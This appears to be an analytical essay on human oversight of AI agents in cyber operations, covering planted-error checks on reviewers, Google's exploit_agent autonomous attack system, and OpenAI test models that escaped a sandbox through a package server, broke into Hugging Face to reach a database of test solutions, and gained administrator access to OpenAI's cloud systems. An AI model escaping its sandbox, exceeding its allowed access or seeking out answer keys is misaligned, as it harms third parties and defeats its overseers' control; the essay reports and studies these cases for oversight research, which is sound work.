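The share of requests refused means little unless somebody has measured how often the agent is wrong. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This is right for a long log but too strict for a short one. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance that 100 requests contain no bad ones is

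0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A perfect reviewer would therefore approve everything in more than a third of such logs. Over 1,000 requests, the chance of approving everything falls to about 1 in 23,000, so an unbroken run of approvals becomes very suspicious.

Refusals don't establish control either. If five of 100 requests are bad, a tester who refuses five at random stops only 0.25 bad requests on average.

Planted errors avoid some of this uncertainty because the client knows the right answer. If the client plants five errors, a tester who catches 80% of such errors has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of approving all five, while one who catches only 30% has a 17% chance. Approving all five is therefore strong evidence that a tester's catch rate is below 80%, but much weaker evidence that it is below 30%.

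They can also flatter the reviewer if they are easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes a measure that would detect this:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors missed ÷ share of independently planted errors missed

A tester who misses 40% of the agent's errors but only 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 4. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but this hypothesis still needs an experiment.

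How an operator responds to an error they know about also helps show whether they were in control. If one of thirteen passwords the agent reported turns out not to work, a careful tester rechecks the other twelve, while a careless one deletes the bad password and carries on. This behavior has to be observed repeatedly, because programmers in one experiment seemed to become more alert only briefly after a visible failure.

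Taking people out of an operation can reveal control they didn't know they had. *we built a hackbot* (2026) describes how security testers connected skills that had worked well on their own machines to an automated system. The dashboard filled with findings, but nearly all were worthless. The testers had thought of the agent as autonomous when they worked with it by hand, but they had constantly redirected it when it got distracted or needed to look more carefully. The change in results without them is strong evidence that their presence had mattered, though it's better evidence that they could make the agent succeed than that they could prevent harm.

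A decoy, such as a fake password that a company leaves for intruders to find, is the nearest equivalent to a planted error, since nobody plants errors in a criminal operator's queue. An operator who approves using the decoy may not be reading the requests, but a good decoy can also fool an expert who reads every one.

### What Google found in exploit_agent

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. At the end of October, its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described "highly-automated intrusions". In November, the group reported finding a system with no human in the loop (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

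Google found a system, which it named exploit_agent, on an exposed server. The system used several AI models to watch for security fixes in popular web software, work out what flaw each fix repaired, write an attack and run it. The same server held data from victims.

Reports on the finding differ on how much of the attack was automatic. Otto quotes Google as claiming that the attackers managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody in the loop. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee described automation with the same limits, from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access. Otto went further, reporting that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion".

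An intrusion usually continues long after the break-in, and the published evidence on the rest of this one is thinner.

| Part of the operation | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Building or installing the system | People, perhaps with AI help |
| Entering the keys that gave it access to AI models | A person, to judge by a note in a settings file |
| Choosing which software to watch | Probably a person, during setup |
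| Favouring French media, entertainment and education websites | Unclear |
| Finding flaws, writing attacks and running them | Agents |
| Exploring victims' systems after a break-in | Unclear, though the server held scripts for this |
| Using or selling the data | Unknown |

The settings file contains a note in Russian to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". Google treats it as a sign of a Russian-speaking user or developer. It also sounds like something an AI assistant would write in a file it had created, to keep its user from pasting secrets into the conversation. If so, AI also did some of the building, but a person still had to supply the keys.

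The pattern of French victims is also ambiguous. The operator may have chosen France, or the system may have been monitoring software that many French websites happen to use.

"Without a human in the loop" also doesn't establish whether anyone was watching. Information Age reports that the system could attack without asking for approval or further instructions. That means nobody had to approve each break-in, but an operator could still have been on the loop, watching the log the whole time. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system could get from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step". His wording is the most careful of these descriptions because it leaves open who set the system up and who was watching it.

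The finding was also the first of its kind that Google had identified, though not necessarily the first ever. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-50020's pipeline, whose agents tested and exploited live web applications without supervision.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Somebody set up exploit_agent to break into other people's systems, whereas nobody seems to have wanted an attack in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face.

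OpenAI was testing how well its models could write working attacks for known software flaws. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the test, ExploitGym, had 898 problems, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to write attack code. The models ran in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was a server that supplied software packages. They escaped through a flaw in that server, then broke into Hugging Face and reached a database that held the test's solutions. Axios reports that OpenAI attributes the models' actions to attempts to complete the tests and says an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion.

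| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use the package server in an unexpected way to communicate with one another |
| Early July | Agents compromise the server and cause an outage |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
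| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI staff find evidence of the escape in internal logs, according to Reuters |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |

The May and early July events come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date of the log review is less certain. Adversa AI, a security company relaying Reuters' account, adds that Reuters couldn't establish why staff checked the logs when they did. Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI told Reuters its report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. OpenAI says in a statement that its security team found the unusual activity internally, but doesn't say when.

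OpenAI's staff were the supervisors, since they set the task, configured the models and kept the logs. It is much less clear whether any of them was watching the agents during the intrusion. If Reuters' dates are right, staff found the evidence about a week after the agents entered Hugging Face and at least five days after Hugging Face had shut them out. That would mean they were out of the loop during the attack, even though they presumably had the authority to end the test at any time.

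The pace of the attack is a weak explanation for any lack of human oversight. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 recovered actions over about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At five seconds per action, one person could have read them all in about 24 hours, and three people could have done so in a working day. GTG-1002's agents, by contrast, made several requests a second at their peak. However, the average hides bursts, and OpenAI may have been running many other tests whose logs looked equally alarming or dull.

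Knowledge was the condition for control that most clearly failed. OpenAI had experts who could judge an attack and several days in which to stop it, but the experts did not know it was happening. The outage in early July should have made them look harder, although an outage is not necessarily caused by an agent.

Axios reports that the agents also compromised OpenAI itself, gaining administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator account. Stopping a run therefore did not remove the access its agents had left for later ones.

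OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses OpenAI of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). These are allegations, and "losing control" could mean another break-in or an agent that briefly ignored an instruction.

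### Two readings of the same year

Anthropic believes that in 2026 agents do most of the work while people still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as those about targets and money. Reports on exploit_agent suggest instead that agents can now run an operation from start to finish on their own. These accounts describe different operations, but the operations are more alike than the accounts imply.

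| Operation | Who approved the break-in | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | An operator | Targets, exploitation, use of credentials and which data to take |
| GTG-50020's unattended pipeline | Nobody, case by case | To switch exploitation on |
| exploit_agent | Nobody, case by case | To set the system up and connect it to AI models |
| Hugging Face | Nobody | To test attack skills, but not to attack Hugging Face |

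If "end-to-end" means that an agent finds a weakness and breaks in without asking, exploit_agent qualifies, but so does GTG-50020's pipeline, which is in Anthropic's own report. If the term covers everything up to the theft, the Hugging Face case is the clearest example, and exploit_agent may or may not qualify. If it means that no person set the agents to work, none of the four qualifies. Even the OpenAI agents, which picked the victim themselves, were pursuing a task people had given them.

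Anthropic's phrase is just as flexible, because if an operator delegates exploitation, one can always conclude that exploitation didn't matter much to that operator. The claim can be tested only if someone establishes beforehand which decisions an operator cares about. The best evidence against it comes from cases in which agents set or negotiated ransoms, since criminals clearly care about money.

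So most of the disagreement is about definition. There is also the factual question of how many operations now run without approvals, which neither company's cases can settle. Anthropic chose the most notable operations it found between December 2025 and August 2026. Google found exploit_agent on one server in the following months. According to Riley, attackers in other intrusions in the same Google report used agent software to automate only separate steps.

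*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count, with a larger and older sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them (560) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Most of these users were therefore getting help with preparation, and only a small minority had an agent moving through a victim's network.

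That fits Anthropic's reading better than the other one, but it is already somewhat out of date. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think better detection may explain some of the increase. They also analysed only accounts they knew enough about, so the percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned, let alone for criminals who use other models.

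### What investigators can see

Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques. They found that the catalogue has no entry for an AI model that carries out an attack without human intervention, or for one that decides by itself to change course.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the way its operators had Claude connect the techniques into one operation, which a list of techniques can't show.

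In the freight-company example, the attack would fall under the same catalogue entries for scanning, break-in and theft whether the operator approved every step or watched with the log open. Anthropic is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE. A new entry for unattended attacks would help, but investigators would still have to find out whether a given attack was unattended, and each has only part of the evidence.

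A model provider such as Anthropic has the operator's instructions, the agent's replies and the time between them. It can't tell whether the operator spent that time reading the replies, which was also true of GTG-1002's reviews. The provider also can't see what the operator does with other models. BOSSAI's operator mostly used local models for attacks, so no provider had a full record.

A victim's traffic and system logs show what reached its machines but rarely who or what decided to send it. Hugging Face had enough evidence to describe an intrusion by autonomous agents but not to tell whose they were, and the information linking them to OpenAI came from OpenAI.

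Investigators who find an attacker's server, as Google did with exploit_agent, may get settings, scripts and stolen data. These are good evidence of what the system could do without permission, but weaker evidence of how the operator used it on a particular day, because someone may have been reading its output on another computer.

Competition organisers can tell much more easily, because they can forbid human involvement and enforce the rule. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which systems working under a strict no-human rule found 54 of 63 planted flaws. Nobody can impose such a rule on criminals, so a claim that a real attack had no human involvement usually rests on finding no sign of a person, even though someone who watched and never intervened would also leave no sign.

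None of these observers can see what an operator was thinking, but some records are better evidence of it than others, and an authorised tester could create such a record deliberately. Ghanem recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before the machine's recommendation appears. If the tester writes "refuse, this looks like the payroll account" and then approves the request after reading the agent's confident explanation, the log shows that the tester understood the danger and that the explanation changed their mind.
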